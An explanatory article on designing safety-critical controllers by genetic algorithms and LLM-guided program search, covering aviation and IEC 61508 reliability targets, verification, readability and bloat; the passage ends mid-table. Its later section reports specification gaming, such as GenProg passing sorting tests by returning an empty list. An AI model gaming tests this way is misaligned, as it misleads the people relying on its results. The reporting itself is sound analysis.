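# Genetic Algorithms and Other Search Methods for Safety-Critical Controllers: Reliability, Certification and Hybrid Designs

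## What is a controller found by search, and what does "reliable enough" mean?

A controller is the rule or program that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. Examples include cruise control in a car and the governor that holds a jet engine at its set speed. Engineers have long designed controllers by hand, using equations that describe the machine. Since the early 1990s they have also used search methods, in which a computer generates many candidate controllers, scores them, usually in a simulator, then keeps and varies the better ones. The best-known search method is the genetic algorithm, which is modelled on natural selection. Search can produce good controllers for machines whose equations are hard to solve. But the result depends partly on chance, and no engineer has derived it from first principles. This matters a great deal in an aeroplane or a chemical works, where a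 wrong command can kill people.

### The feedback loop

A controller acts on a machine or process that engineers call the plant, such as an engine, an aircraft or a rolling mill. The controller and the plant form a loop. In an engine governor, the pilot's lever sets the command, which is the speed the engine should hold. A sensor measures the actual speed. The controller subtracts the measured speed from the command to get the error, uses the error to compute how far the fuel valve should open, and sends that figure to an actuator, the motor that moves the valve. The engine speeds up or slows down, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

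Some limits of this loop apply to every controller, however it was designed. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes two, controllability and observability. A state of the plant is controllable if some control signal can bring it about, and observable if the output measurements reveal it. A failed sensor can make a state unobservable, and the controller then cannot use that state to steady the plant. The study also defines a robust controller as one that stays stable and performs as designed despite uncertainties in the plant and disturbances that the model left out.

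One of the simplest controllers in wide use is the proportional-integral (PI) controller. It computes the actuator setting u from the error e with two fixed numbers, the gains Kp and Ki:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt

The proportional term responds to the current error. On its own, it leaves the engine short of the target, because the valve stays open only while some error remains. The integral term adds up past error and keeps adjusting the valve until the error is gone. Tuning the controller means choosing Kp and Ki.

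### Two generations of a genetic algorithm

Fleming and Purshouse, in *Genetic algorithms in control systems engineering*, an introduction from around 2000, trace the use of genetic algorithms for this kind of tuning back to 1991. An invented engine shows the steps. Let v be its speed as a fraction of the target, and let u = 1 be the throttle setting that holds the target speed. The engine obeys dv/dt = u − v, with time in seconds. Every candidate faces the same trial: bring the engine from rest to v = 1. Its cost is

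J = ∫ [ e² + 0.1 · (u − 1)² ] dt

so a candidate loses points for being slow to reach the target and for working the throttle hard. Normally a simulator would supply J. This engine is simple enough for a formula, with which a reader can check the figures below:

J = [ 1 + 1/Ki + 0.1 · ( (Kp − 1)² + (Ki − 1)²/Ki ) ] / [ 2 · (1 + Kp) ]

The fitness function, the score that the search tries to raise, is 1/J.

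| Generation | Candidate | Kp | Ki | Cost J | Fitness 1/J | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.763 | 1.31 | random |
| 1 | B | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.281 | 3.56 | random |
| 1 | C | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.350 | 2.86 | random |
| 1 | D | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.316 | 3.17 | random |
| 2 | B | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.281 | 3.56 | kept from generation 1 |
| 2 | E | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.248 | 4.03 | crossover of B and D |
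| 2 | F | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.268 | 3.73 | crossover of B and D, then mutation |
| 2 | G | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.497 | 2.01 | random |

The algorithm starts with four random pairs of gains, A to D, and scores them. It selects parents by tournament, drawing two candidates at random and keeping the fitter one. B beats A and D beats C, so B and D become parents. Crossover then swaps their integral gains, producing one child with gains 4.0 and 6.0 and another with 2.0 and 0.8. The second child has a mediocre fitness of 2.55. Mutation adds a random amount, in this case 1.5, to its integral gain, which raises its fitness to 3.73. The algorithm also copies the best candidate of the old generation unchanged, a precaution called elitism, and fills the last place with a new random candidate, which scores poorly.

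Average fitness has risen from 2.73 to 3.33, and the best from 3.56 to 4.03. If E and F now become parents, one of their children has gains of 4.0 and 2.3 and a cost of 0.241. Calculus gives the true optimum for this engine, with both gains equal to √11, about 3.32, and a cost of 0.232. Two rounds of breeding have therefore come within 4 per cent of the minimum cost. The search was unnecessary here because the optimum can be found with algebra, which Fleming and Purshouse recommend wherever it is available. They consider the genetic algorithm worth using on plants that are strongly nonlinear, noisy or poorly understood, where conventional methods stall.

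Practical searches are larger. Fleming and Purshouse put the usual population at 20 to 100 candidates, with a typical new generation made up of about 70 per cent offspring, 20 per cent survivors and 10 per cent newcomers. People still make the decisions that shape the result, such as choosing the factor 0.1 in the cost above. That factor sets how much speed of response the designer will give up for a calmer throttle, and a different factor would lead the search to a different controller. Multiobjective genetic algorithms avoid fixing this trade-off in advance. They keep a set of candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective, and the designer chooses among them. Fonseca and Fleming tuned a speed governor for the Rolls-Royce Pegasus jet engine this way in 1998, and only a small proportion of the set was relevant in practice.

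A designer can build a safety limit into the search in three ways. The most efficient is to encode candidates so that none can break the limit, but this is often impossible. The designer can instead heavily penalize any candidate that breaks the limit, or treat the limit as one more objective. A penalty misses any violation that does not occur in the simulated trials.

### Other search methods

Genetic programming evolves formulas or whole programs, whereas the example above evolved two numbers. Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues use it in *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020) because a designer rarely knows beforehand what structure the controller should have. Their candidates are expression trees built from state variables, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication. Crossover swaps branches between two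 trees, and mutation replaces a branch with a new random one.

Evolution strategies work on lists of real numbers, as the PI example does, but rely mainly on mutation and adjust the size of the random steps during the search. Neuroevolution uses evolutionary search to vary the connection weights of a neural network, and sometimes its wiring as well. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate, which suits cases where only a few trials are practical. Dynamic programming works backwards through a model of the plant and computes, for every state, the command with the best expected total score. It uses no random variation, and its result is often a large table. In LLM-guided program search, a large language model writes and revises candidate programs, and a separate program scores them to determine which are kept.

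In all of these methods, a person defines a score, a simulator or some other model of the plant usually supplies the data to compute it, and the procedure returns the candidate controller that scores best. Verdier and colleagues evolve a population of candidates using a finite number of simulations, then submit only the fittest one to a separate mathematical check. The check is necessary because a top score covers only the simulated cases.

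### What "reliable enough" means in figures

Civil aviation has the most explicit targets. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the rules for large aeroplanes, defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure when needed would be catastrophic. The circular sorts failure conditions into five classes by their effects and sets an allowable average probability per flight hour for every class except the one for failures with no effect on safety.

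| Class | Typical effect | Allowable probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | significantly smaller margins, passengers in distress and perhaps injured | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | large loss of margins, overloaded crew, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
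| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure is one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, far more than any test programme can fly. The FAA traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, when British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in ten million hours for all systems together. Officials then assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The target therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. Because it is a round number based on rough estimates, the FAA allows that a calculated value up to three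 times too high can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. Meeting the target numerically is not enough to prove compliance.

A second rule applies alongside the number: with narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. This is why airliners have duplicate or triplicate computers. The extra computers protect against a broken chip, but not against a badly chosen gain if they all run the same controller.

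Outside aviation, the usual reference is IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Under it, engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how much risk the function has to remove. They measure reliability as the probability of failure when needed for equipment that acts rarely, such as an emergency shut-off valve, and as the rate of dangerous failures per hour for equipment that acts often or continuously.

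| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in its guidance on control systems at hazardous sites, gives 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour as the lowest rate that anyone may claim. Aviation sets its upper limit for catastrophic failures at about the same rate. Factories can often accept a less reliable controller because they can divide the work. An ordinary process controller keeps the plant within its normal range, and a separate protection system shuts the plant down if it strays. The HSE then does not class the ordinary controller as safety-related, provided that its owner claims no failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for it. The protection system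 must be independent, and its designers must allow for how often the controller will require it to act. A controller found by a genetic algorithm would have to meet a far less strict requirement in that position than it would controlling an aeroplane's elevator, because an aeroplane can't shut down in flight.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a high-pressure shut-off system with three pressure sensors, duplicated and triplicated electronics and two valves. The first calculation puts the probability of failure on demand at 0.00129, a 777-fold reduction in risk. More realistic assumptions about shared causes of failure and imperfect maintenance tests cut the reduction to 295-fold, still within SIL 2. The valves account for about 80 per cent of the final probability of failure and the electronics for less than a tenth of one per cent. These calculations cover only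 random hardware failures. They leave out whether the program in the electronics closes the valves at the right pressure, which matters more than these figures for a controller found by search.

Aviation regulators also make this distinction. The FAA separates failures, in which a part stops working as intended, from errors, such as a mistake in the requirements or design. A frozen controller, one that no longer changes once it is in service, does not wear out. If its formula gives a dangerous command at some rare combination of speed and load, that error was present when the search ended and will recur whenever the combination does. The FAA relies on exhaustive testing to find such errors in simple systems. For complex systems, where nobody can test every state, it accepts development assurance, a planned programme of checks on requirements, design and code that becomes more rigorous with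 the severity of what could go wrong (for software, the main standard is DO-178C). IEC 61508 likewise assigns software methods to each level. For a controller's logic, "reliable enough" therefore means having strong enough evidence that no dangerous mistake remains, and the billion-hour figure is mainly a guide to how strong that evidence must be.

### Reliability, safety and the words for checking them

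Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A system can have one without the other. A governor that follows its specification perfectly for thirty years is reliable, but it may still wreck the engine if the specification omits an overspeed limit. A gas turbine on the ground that shuts down at every brief sensor fluctuation is unreliable but fairly safe. The same response would be dangerous in a single-engined aircraft.

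Verification shows that a design meets its stated requirements, by test, analysis or proof. Suppose the engine in the example must never exceed its target speed by more than 5 per cent. Solving the equations for candidate B, the winner of the first generation, gives an overshoot of 14.5 per cent, so B fails. E overshoots by 3.7 per cent and passes, as does its child with gains 4.0 and 2.3, which does not overshoot. The cost contained no term for overshoot, so B's high score was not evidence of whether it would meet this requirement.

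Validation means checking that the requirements are complete and correct. For example, developers check whether the turbine blades can withstand the 5 per cent limit and whether a requirement for a sudden loss of load is missing. The FAA expects developers to do both verification and validation. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that the system meets the applicable safety rules. The authority bases that decision largely on the developer's evidence. Part of that evidence is traceability, a documented link in both directions between each requirement and the part of the design that meets it.

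Some controllers found by search are hard to trace to their requirements. In a PI controller, an engineer can point to the integral term as the part that removes lasting error. Training a neural network spreads each behaviour over many weights, and Wilkinson and colleagues observe that engineers often cannot connect such a network to its requirements by inspection. Developers must then establish the link by demonstrating that the network behaves as specified.

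### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Genetic algorithms do not always find a good controller. Fleming and Purshouse note that researchers commonly repeat a benchmark run twenty or thirty times because the outcome varies, and they doubt that the supporting theory would convince standards agencies. Wilkinson and colleagues write that genetic programming is a random process that "can never guarantee results", and they think it extremely unlikely that anyone would consider it as an adaptive system for civil aircraft.

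We can also judge whether the particular frozen controller that a search returned is good enough without knowing how it was found. The gains 4.0 and 2.3 produce the same commands whether they came from a genetic algorithm, a textbook or a guess, and the overshoot calculation above did not use their origin. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise find that when adaptation happens only during development and the design is then fixed, the safety concerns are similar to those of any other fixed design, and they expect developers to verify whatever candidates a genetic algorithm proposes. They warn that such candidates may be nonlinear, so their response can change sharply between two tested points, and verifying them may be more like verifying a fixed neural network than doing the few lines of algebra that suffice for two gains.

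## What have evolved controllers looked like, and can a reviewer follow them?

The form of a frozen controller largely determines how hard it is to check. Engineers have evolved controllers ranging from a pair of gains to whole programs and neural networks. In general, the more structure the designer fixes before the search, the easier the result is to review, but the fewer designs the search can find.

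### Gains in a fixed structure

Most early work kept a standard controller and used the search to set its gains. This was usually a PID controller, which adds a derivative term to the PI controller so that the command also depends on how fast the error is changing. In the applications that Fleming and Purshouse survey, researchers first used genetic algorithms to find rough starting values for PID gains, and later to tune sets of PI controllers for plants with several interacting inputs and outputs. A reviewer of such a controller sees a structure that engineers have analysed for decades, in which the purpose of every gain is known.

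Some designers were more cautious and had the search choose only the settings of an established design method, which then computed the controller. Dakev and colleagues did this in 1997 for the suspension of a magnetically levitated train, which is unstable without constant active control. They used the H-infinity method, which designs a controller to tolerate a stated amount of error in the model of the plant. Every candidate was therefore robust in that sense, and the search only had to balance the air gap under the train against the passengers' comfort. Chen and Cheng (1998) instead used the Routh-Hurwitz criterion, an algebraic test of stability, to find the admissible parameter values and confined the genetic algorithm to those. In both designs the assurance of stability comes from mathematics and holds as far as the model of the plant does, and the search uses the score only to choose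 among candidates that already meet the stability condition.

A fixed controller structure helps a reviewer when something goes wrong, as work on a small helicopter shows. In *Robustness analysis of evolutionary controller tuning using real systems*, Gongora, Passow and Hopgood (2009) evolved PID controllers for an indoor model with a 34-centimetre rotor span that weighed about 210 grams. They scored every candidate on the helicopter itself because they did not trust a simulator to capture its behaviour. Each candidate consisted of five whole numbers, which set the three gains and two limits on the error that the integral term could accumulate. Each run tested 20 candidates per generation for 30 generations.

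To tune the heading controller, the team mounted the helicopter on a turntable, turned its nose 90 degrees to one side and then the other, and added up the squared errors as the controller brought it back. Each candidate took about 40 seconds, half of that for cooling, so a run of 600 trials lasted almost seven hours. For altitude, they built a light stand that held the helicopter level and let it climb to 1.4 metres, with springs to carry the stand's weight. The same gains scored differently from one trial to the next, so at the end they retested several of the best candidates and chose the one that performed most consistently.

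Then they let the helicopter fly freely with both controllers running. The heading controller held steady with a constant offset, but the altitude controller became very unstable, which the team traced to its integral gain. The springs had cancelled the stand's weight but not its mass, so the helicopter had responded sluggishly during tuning, and the search had raised the integral gain to compensate. Without the extra mass, that gain was far too high. The team set it to zero, and the helicopter held its altitude much better. This was a case of the reality gap even though no simulator was involved. The fault was easy to find and repair because it came from one number with a known role. The paper does not compare the evolved gains with the hand-tuned gains used to set the search's limits, so it gives no evidence that the search did better than an engineer.

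Subbu, Goebel and Frederick also applied evolutionary search to aircraft engines in *Evolutionary design and optimization of aircraft engine controllers* (2005). At NASA, Litt, Kratz and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in *Transient Optimization of an Electrified Gas Turbine Engine Using Machine Learning* (2024) to choose how fast fuel flow may rise during acceleration and how much power electric machines on the engine's shafts should add or absorb at the same time. The FAA requires an engine to accelerate from idle to high power within a specified time, without stalling or overheating. Designers therefore keep the compressor well away from the conditions in which it stalls. In a typical worst-case budget that Litt and colleagues quote, this reserve is 24.4 per cent, of which 12 points cover the temporary loss of margin during acceleration. Earlier NASA studies had found that an engine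 with an optimised fuel schedule could meet the time limit with a smaller reserve, which would allow a more efficient engine.

This work was all done in simulation, on a model of a concept engine for about 2035. The evolved fuel schedule is one part of a controller that people designed. PI controllers compute the fuel command, separate limiters guard against overspeed and excessive temperature, and a fixed decision rule picks among their outputs. A reviewer can plot the schedule as a curve and trace it to the requirements on acceleration time and stall. Overspeed protection is a separate part that the reviewer can also trace, and the search did not vary it. Litt and colleagues simulated a new engine at sea level on a standard 15-degree day, and worn engines stall more easily, so the reviewer can also see what evidence to ask for next.

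### Fuzzy rule bases

A fuzzy controller replaces the formula with rules in something close to ordinary language, such as "if the engine is very slow, add a lot of fuel". Membership functions determine how well each label fits a measurement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an engine is running 6 per cent below its target speed, which counts as "slightly slow" to degree 0.4 and "very slow" to degree 0.6. The rule for "slightly slow" adds 2 units of fuel and the rule for "very slow" adds 10. A common method takes the weighted average, 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 10 = 6.8 units. The command therefore changes smoothly with speed, even though each rule specifies a fixed amount of fuel.

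The search can adjust the membership functions, the rules or both. According to Fleming and Purshouse, researchers who adjust only the membership functions tend to argue that engineers already know roughly what the rules should be, but not where "slightly slow" should end and "very slow" begin. Keeping the rules fixed also saves computing time and helps a reviewer, who can compare rules written by people with the requirements and then check how far the search has moved the boundaries. Other researchers have evolved the rules themselves. In 1996, Matsuura and colleagues evolved rules that set the target for an ordinary PI controller in the mashing stage of saké brewing.

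At least one fuzzy controller of this kind has flown. Phillips, Karr and Walker (1996) used a genetic algorithm to set the parameters of a fuzzy flight controller for the Huey, a full-size military helicopter, scoring the candidates on a numerical model. The controller's rules were readable, but Gongora and colleagues recount that tests on the real helicopter revealed oscillations and a small design problem, neither of which had appeared in simulation.

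Fuzzy controllers also become hard to read as the number of inputs grows. With three labels per input, covering every combination takes 9 rules for two inputs and 3⁶ = 729 for six. A genetic fuzzy tree avoids this growth by linking many small fuzzy systems, each with only a few inputs, which a genetic algorithm tunes together. Five two-input systems can combine six inputs with 5 · 9 = 45 rules. But the systems pass intermediate values to one another, and a reviewer can interpret these only if the designer gave them a meaning from the start.

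The best-known genetic fuzzy tree is ALPHA, an agent for simulated air combat that Nicholas Ernest and colleagues presented in 2016. Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, flew against it in a simulator and lost repeatedly. Beating a human expert is impressive, but success in mock combat doesn't show that a controller rarely issues dangerous commands. A reviewer can read any one of ALPHA's rules, but each command results from many rules in several linked systems. The reviewer therefore has to check the rules' combined effect, and for fuzzy controllers, formal methods are better suited to this than reading.

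### Programs

Genetic programming searches over a controller's structure as well as its numerical parameters. Around 2000, John Koza and colleagues used it to evolve complete controllers as block diagrams, with 66 linked populations of 1,000 candidates each. Fleming and Purshouse report that this search reinvented the PI and PID controllers, along with another patented design that uses the second derivative of the error. A reviewer would find these results easy to accept because engineers already understood the structures, but an unrestricted search won't necessarily produce familiar ones.

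Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2018), in *Interpretable policies for reinforcement learning by genetic programming*, explicitly aimed for readable controllers. Reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually a neural network, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Hein and colleagues instead evolved short formulas, using a model of the plant built from recorded data. They tested this on two classic exercises, a cart that balances a pole and a car that must rock its way up a hill, and on a simulated industrial plant. Formulas evolved to imitate a neural network that already performed well did worse than those evolved directly for reward. This suggests that a designer who wants a readable controller should search for one from the outset instead of translating a network afterwards.

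Later searches have used large language models to produce new candidates. Random crossover often yields nonsense, whereas a language model can take some account of what a program does when revising it. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to write and revise short Python programs for LunarLander, a simple simulation of landing a craft on a pad. At each step the program reads eight quantities, including height, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. The paper compared three search strategies, each limited to about 45 calls to the model. Two of them averaged 9 and 6 points over five runs. The third, which also gave the model information about how earlier candidates had failed, averaged 67.

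With about 200 calls, this third strategy produced a 59-line program that averaged 144 points. A neural network with about 10,000 parameters, trained by a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on a similar number of simulated steps, averaged 214. But the program succeeded in 70 per cent of its landings, compared with 60 per cent for the network. Guo and colleagues conclude that the program is more reliable "in safety-critical metrics".

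Their figures don't support that conclusion well. They count a landing as a success if it scores at least 200 points, but the score rewards saving fuel and landing precisely as well as not crashing, and they don't report the number of crashes. If 70 per cent of the program's landings scored at least 200, those landings contributed at least 140 points to its average of 144. The other 30 per cent therefore averaged at most about 13 points, so many of them must have gone badly wrong. The researchers themselves say that evolved programs tend either to succeed decisively or to fail completely. The network averaged 214 ± 27. If the 27 is the spread between landings, most of the network's failures were probably safe landings that scored just under 200, since a crash would have scored hundreds of points less. In that case the network was the safer controller. The researchers also scored candidates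 on ten landings each, and if the success rates are based on ten landings too, the program succeeded on only one more landing than the network.

*EvoSignal* (2026) offers stronger evidence of performance, in a setting where the designers fixed more of the program's structure. It describes a search for programs that control traffic lights. Every 30 seconds, a program chooses which phase (a group of traffic movements whose paths do not cross) gets the green light. The researchers divided each program into three functions. One computes quantities such as queue lengths, another gives each phase a priority, and an optional third adjusts the priorities for traffic elsewhere in the network. The search started from 11 programs based on known control ideas, and two language models revised the code for 200 rounds. The finished program runs without a language model.

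The researchers tested the programs in simulation on road networks from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. The table gives results for the Jinan scenario used for the search. Max-pressure is a hand-built rule that favours the phase with the greatest difference between the upstream and downstream queues.

| Controller | Travel time (s) | Queue (vehicles) | Waiting time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
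| Max-pressure, hand-built | 281.6 | 170.7 | 44.5 |
| Advanced-CoLight, neural network | 274.7 | 160.9 | 49.3 |
| LightGPT, language model that picks each phase | 274.0 | 159.4 | 43.2 |
| Evolved program, default score | 277.7 | 163.3 | 34.3 |
| Evolved program, score weighted to travel time and queues | 271.9 | 155.5 | 42.0 |

Across five scenarios, the default program cut waiting time by 16.8 to 49.2 per cent compared with the best of 12 other controllers in each. It also beat max-pressure on all three measures in every scenario. The researchers reused it unchanged in Hangzhou, so its gains were not limited to one set of roads. These results call for some caution because the figures for the other 12 controllers come from earlier publications, the evolved program was the best of three runs, and its advantage did not hold uniformly in heavier traffic. Four of the 12 had shorter travel times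 in the table's scenario. The result also depends on the score, as the table's last row shows, since a different weighting produced a program with shorter journeys and longer waits.

For a reviewer, the division of work between the simulator and the program matters more than these percentages. The simulator enforces a five-second yellow light at every change and lets the program choose only phases without conflicting movements. A bad program can therefore lengthen queues, but it cannot give a green light to crossing streams of traffic. The researchers also tried evolving the controller as one undivided block of code. The best run of this version scored about as well as the best run with three functions, though results varied much more between runs. In this study, dividing the code into three functions made it easier to review and reduced performance little or not at all.

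### Neural networks

Evolved neural networks are the hardest controllers for a reviewer to follow. In an early example that Fleming and Purshouse describe, Ichikawa and Sawa (1992) replaced a conventional controller with a network, fixing its wiring and using a genetic algorithm to choose the weights. They liked the method because it needed only a performance score, not examples of correct commands. Angeline and colleagues (1994) evolved the wiring as well, without crossover. They argued that a network spreads its processing over all its connections, so pieces of two good networks are unlikely to work when joined.

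Crossover fails when parts of a network do nothing useful once moved elsewhere. Such a network is also hard to review, because these parts seldom have a job of their own that a reviewer could match with a requirement. The reviewer therefore has to judge the behaviour of the network as a whole.

There is little evidence from outside simulation for any of these forms. The two helicopter controllers that flew, one with evolved gains and one with evolved fuzzy parameters, both showed faults that had not appeared during tuning. An evolved antenna has had more success in space. NASA's three ST5 satellites, launched in 2006, carried a small bent-wire antenna whose shape an evolutionary algorithm had found. This shows that a search can produce sound hardware, but an antenna issues no commands, and engineers can measure its signal on the ground before launch. Its success therefore doesn't settle whether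 a controller found by search would behave safely when controlling a moving machine.

### What a reader can do with a readable controller

Guo and colleagues argue that people can review, audit and certify a 59-line program in ways that are impossible for a network with 10,000 parameters. They did not carry out such a review, but the simplified excerpt they published is enough to try one. The program divides the descent into three phases by height. In the lowest phase, it fires the main engine whenever the craft is falling faster than 0.2 (in the simulation's units). A reviewer can match that line to a requirement for a soft touchdown and ask whether 0.2 is the right limit.

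Reading the code can also uncover faults. In the highest phase, the excerpt fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0, before checking its tilt. If the craft were upside down and falling that fast, the engine would push it towards the ground. This state is a counterexample to any requirement that braking must slow the descent, unless the full program, which handles some further cases of rotation and leg contact, catches it. Trials that start with the craft roughly upright might never reach this state, so the score could stay high despite the fault.

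A fault found this way is usually simple to repair. An engineer could move the tilt check ahead of the braking rule without changing anything else. They would then repeat the tests, because the change would affect every fast descent with the craft tilted. The helicopter team's repair was even simpler, since they only had to set one gain to zero. Correcting a network would normally mean retraining it, which can change its behaviour everywhere.

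A reviewer could ask similar questions about the traffic programs. Both selected programs give a phase more priority the longer it has gone without service, so that no one waits too long, but the program tuned for travel time and queues caps this bonus. A reviewer who reads that line will want to know whether a single car on a side road could wait indefinitely while the main road stays busy. The average waiting times in the table don't show whether this can happen, but the reviewer can see from the code which test to run.

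### What reading does not establish

A readable controller can still be wrong. Candidate B in the engine example had only two gains, yet it exceeded the overshoot limit. No one could see this from the gains alone, because overshoot depends on how the controller and the engine interact over time. Problems are even harder to spot by reading a traffic program that runs at 12 or 16 junctions at once, because each decision changes the queues at the next junction.

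Code written by a language model usually comes with an explanation, but *EvoSignal* warns that a revision may behave differently from its explanation. A reviewer who trusts the comments may then approve the code without noticing what it actually does. The paper also points out that a single revision often changes several things together, so a higher score does not reveal which change helped or under what traffic conditions. To find out, someone would have to remove the changes one at a time and rerun the simulations. Without that work, a reviewer can see what a line computes but not why the controller needs it.

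Some experimental evidence also suggests that seeing how a model works can make people less alert to its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of flats with the help of a statistical model. Participants who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large error, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. These were members of the public, and a trained engineer with test results and plenty of time may well do better with control code. Still, the finding is a reason to measure how many faults reviewers catch, for example by planting known faults in evolved controllers, before giving readability much weight in a safety argument.

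Readability is not always necessary, either. Aviation authorities have accepted ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system whose logic is a huge table of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Readability is best regarded as a way to reduce the work of other checks and help reviewers see where to look. It also makes repairs easier, but the evidence that the controller meets its requirements has to come from tests, analysis or proof.

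### Programs that swell with useless code

Whatever readability is worth, genetic programming tends to erode it. Evolved programs often grow much longer than their behaviour requires, which researchers call bloat, and Fleming and Purshouse note that they can contain redundant pathways. The following two formulas for a fuel command, with e as the error and v as the engine's speed, always give the same result:

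u = 2 · e

u = 2 · e + (v − v) · (3 · e + 7)

Since v − v is always zero, nothing after the first term affects the command, and the two formulas earn the same score. Drawn as expression trees, the short formula has 3 nodes (the multiplication sign, the 2 and the e) and the long one has 13. Crossover replaces the branch at a randomly chosen node. In the short formula, almost any replacement changes the command, usually for the worse. In the long one, 5 of the 13 nodes lie inside the last bracket, where a replacement has no effect because the result is multiplied by zero. The long formula's offspring are therefore more likely to inherit its full score, so the padding spreads over many generations.

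Bloat is a direct problem for traceability, because ten of the long formula's 13 nodes serve no requirement. In this formula, a reviewer can see at once that those nodes do nothing. In a real program, the useless part may be a branch whose condition never holds in any state the plant can reach, and showing this can take longer than checking the rest of the program.

Designers limit bloat in several ways. The simplest is to set a maximum depth for the expression tree before the search begins. Another is to subtract a penalty for size from the score. With a penalty of 0.01 per node, the short formula loses 0.03 and the long one 0.13, so the short one now scores higher. Marenbach and colleagues (1997) similarly penalised complexity when they evolved block-diagram models of a fermentation process. They used their own judgement to give each type of block a complexity value, then scored candidates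 on both accuracy and total complexity. The result gave them insight into the process that a neural network could not. A third way is to treat simplicity as a separate objective. Chipperfield and Fleming (1996) did this for a gas turbine controller, alongside objectives such as speed of response and overshoot, so that designers could see how much performance they would lose by choosing a simpler controller.

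Searches guided by language models may produce less bloat, but the evidence so far is weak. Guo and colleagues did not penalize length, and they report that their longer search shortened the program from 80 lines to 59 while improving its score. But elsewhere in the paper they say that programs from the shorter search were 30 to 50 lines long, which would mean that the longer search made them grow.

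Size penalties can also make a controller less safe. Suppose a candidate engine controller includes a branch that cuts the fuel if speed rises more than 5 per cent above the target. If the engine never goes that fast in any simulated trial, the branch adds nothing to the score and the penalty applies to it just as it does to v − v, so the search will tend to delete it. Designers can prevent this by adding trials in which the engine does overspeed, so that the branch improves the score. They can also keep such protections outside the evolved part, as NASA did with the limiters in its engine model and as the traffic simulator does with the yellow light.

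## Why can a controller that wins the search fail in use?

A search keeps the candidate with the highest score, so its winner can be trusted only as far as the score predicts behaviour in service. Three faults, each needing a different remedy, can make a high score misleading. The fitness function may omit something that matters, the simulator or test rig may differ from the real plant in a way that raises the candidate's score, or the candidate may have scored well by chance in its trials.

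### When the score leaves something out

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised them. In one of the best known, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, along with the neural networks that moved them. He hoped they would walk or crawl, and scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search instead produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. Falling gave them a high speed during the short test, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

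Sometimes a repair creates a new loophole. In later work, Krcah wanted creatures that could jump, so he scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground, and some creatures appeared to jump almost ten times better than before. These creatures had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Krcah discovered the trick only by watching them move.

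The same thing happens when the score comes from software tests, as it may in a search for control programs. GenProg, a genetic programming system that repairs faulty software, scores candidates by the number of tests they pass. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

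Lehman and colleagues chose their stories for being surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often this happens. But they think it is probably the most common way evolutionary search surprises its users. They attribute it to experts knowing many things they never think to write into a score. One search produced a lens system that met the formal specification and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

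A controller's score can omit the stability margin, the amount by which the plant may differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. In the invented engine example described earlier, suppose the designer drops the penalty for working the throttle hard and scores only the squared error. To keep the algebra short, let both gains equal K. The total squared error is then 1/(2K), so a higher gain always scores better, and the search will raise K to the highest value the designer allows.

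In the model, the engine is stable at any positive gain. A real engine takes some time to respond to a sensor reading, because the computer and the fuel valve both add delay. With a delay of T seconds, the cost becomes

J = (1 + sin KT) / (2K · cos KT)

as long as KT is below π/2 (angles in radians). At π/2 the loop stops settling, and beyond it the speed swings more and more widely. The longest delay that the loop can tolerate, its delay margin, is therefore π/(2K) seconds.

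| Both gains, K | Cost with no delay | Cost with a 0.2 s delay | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
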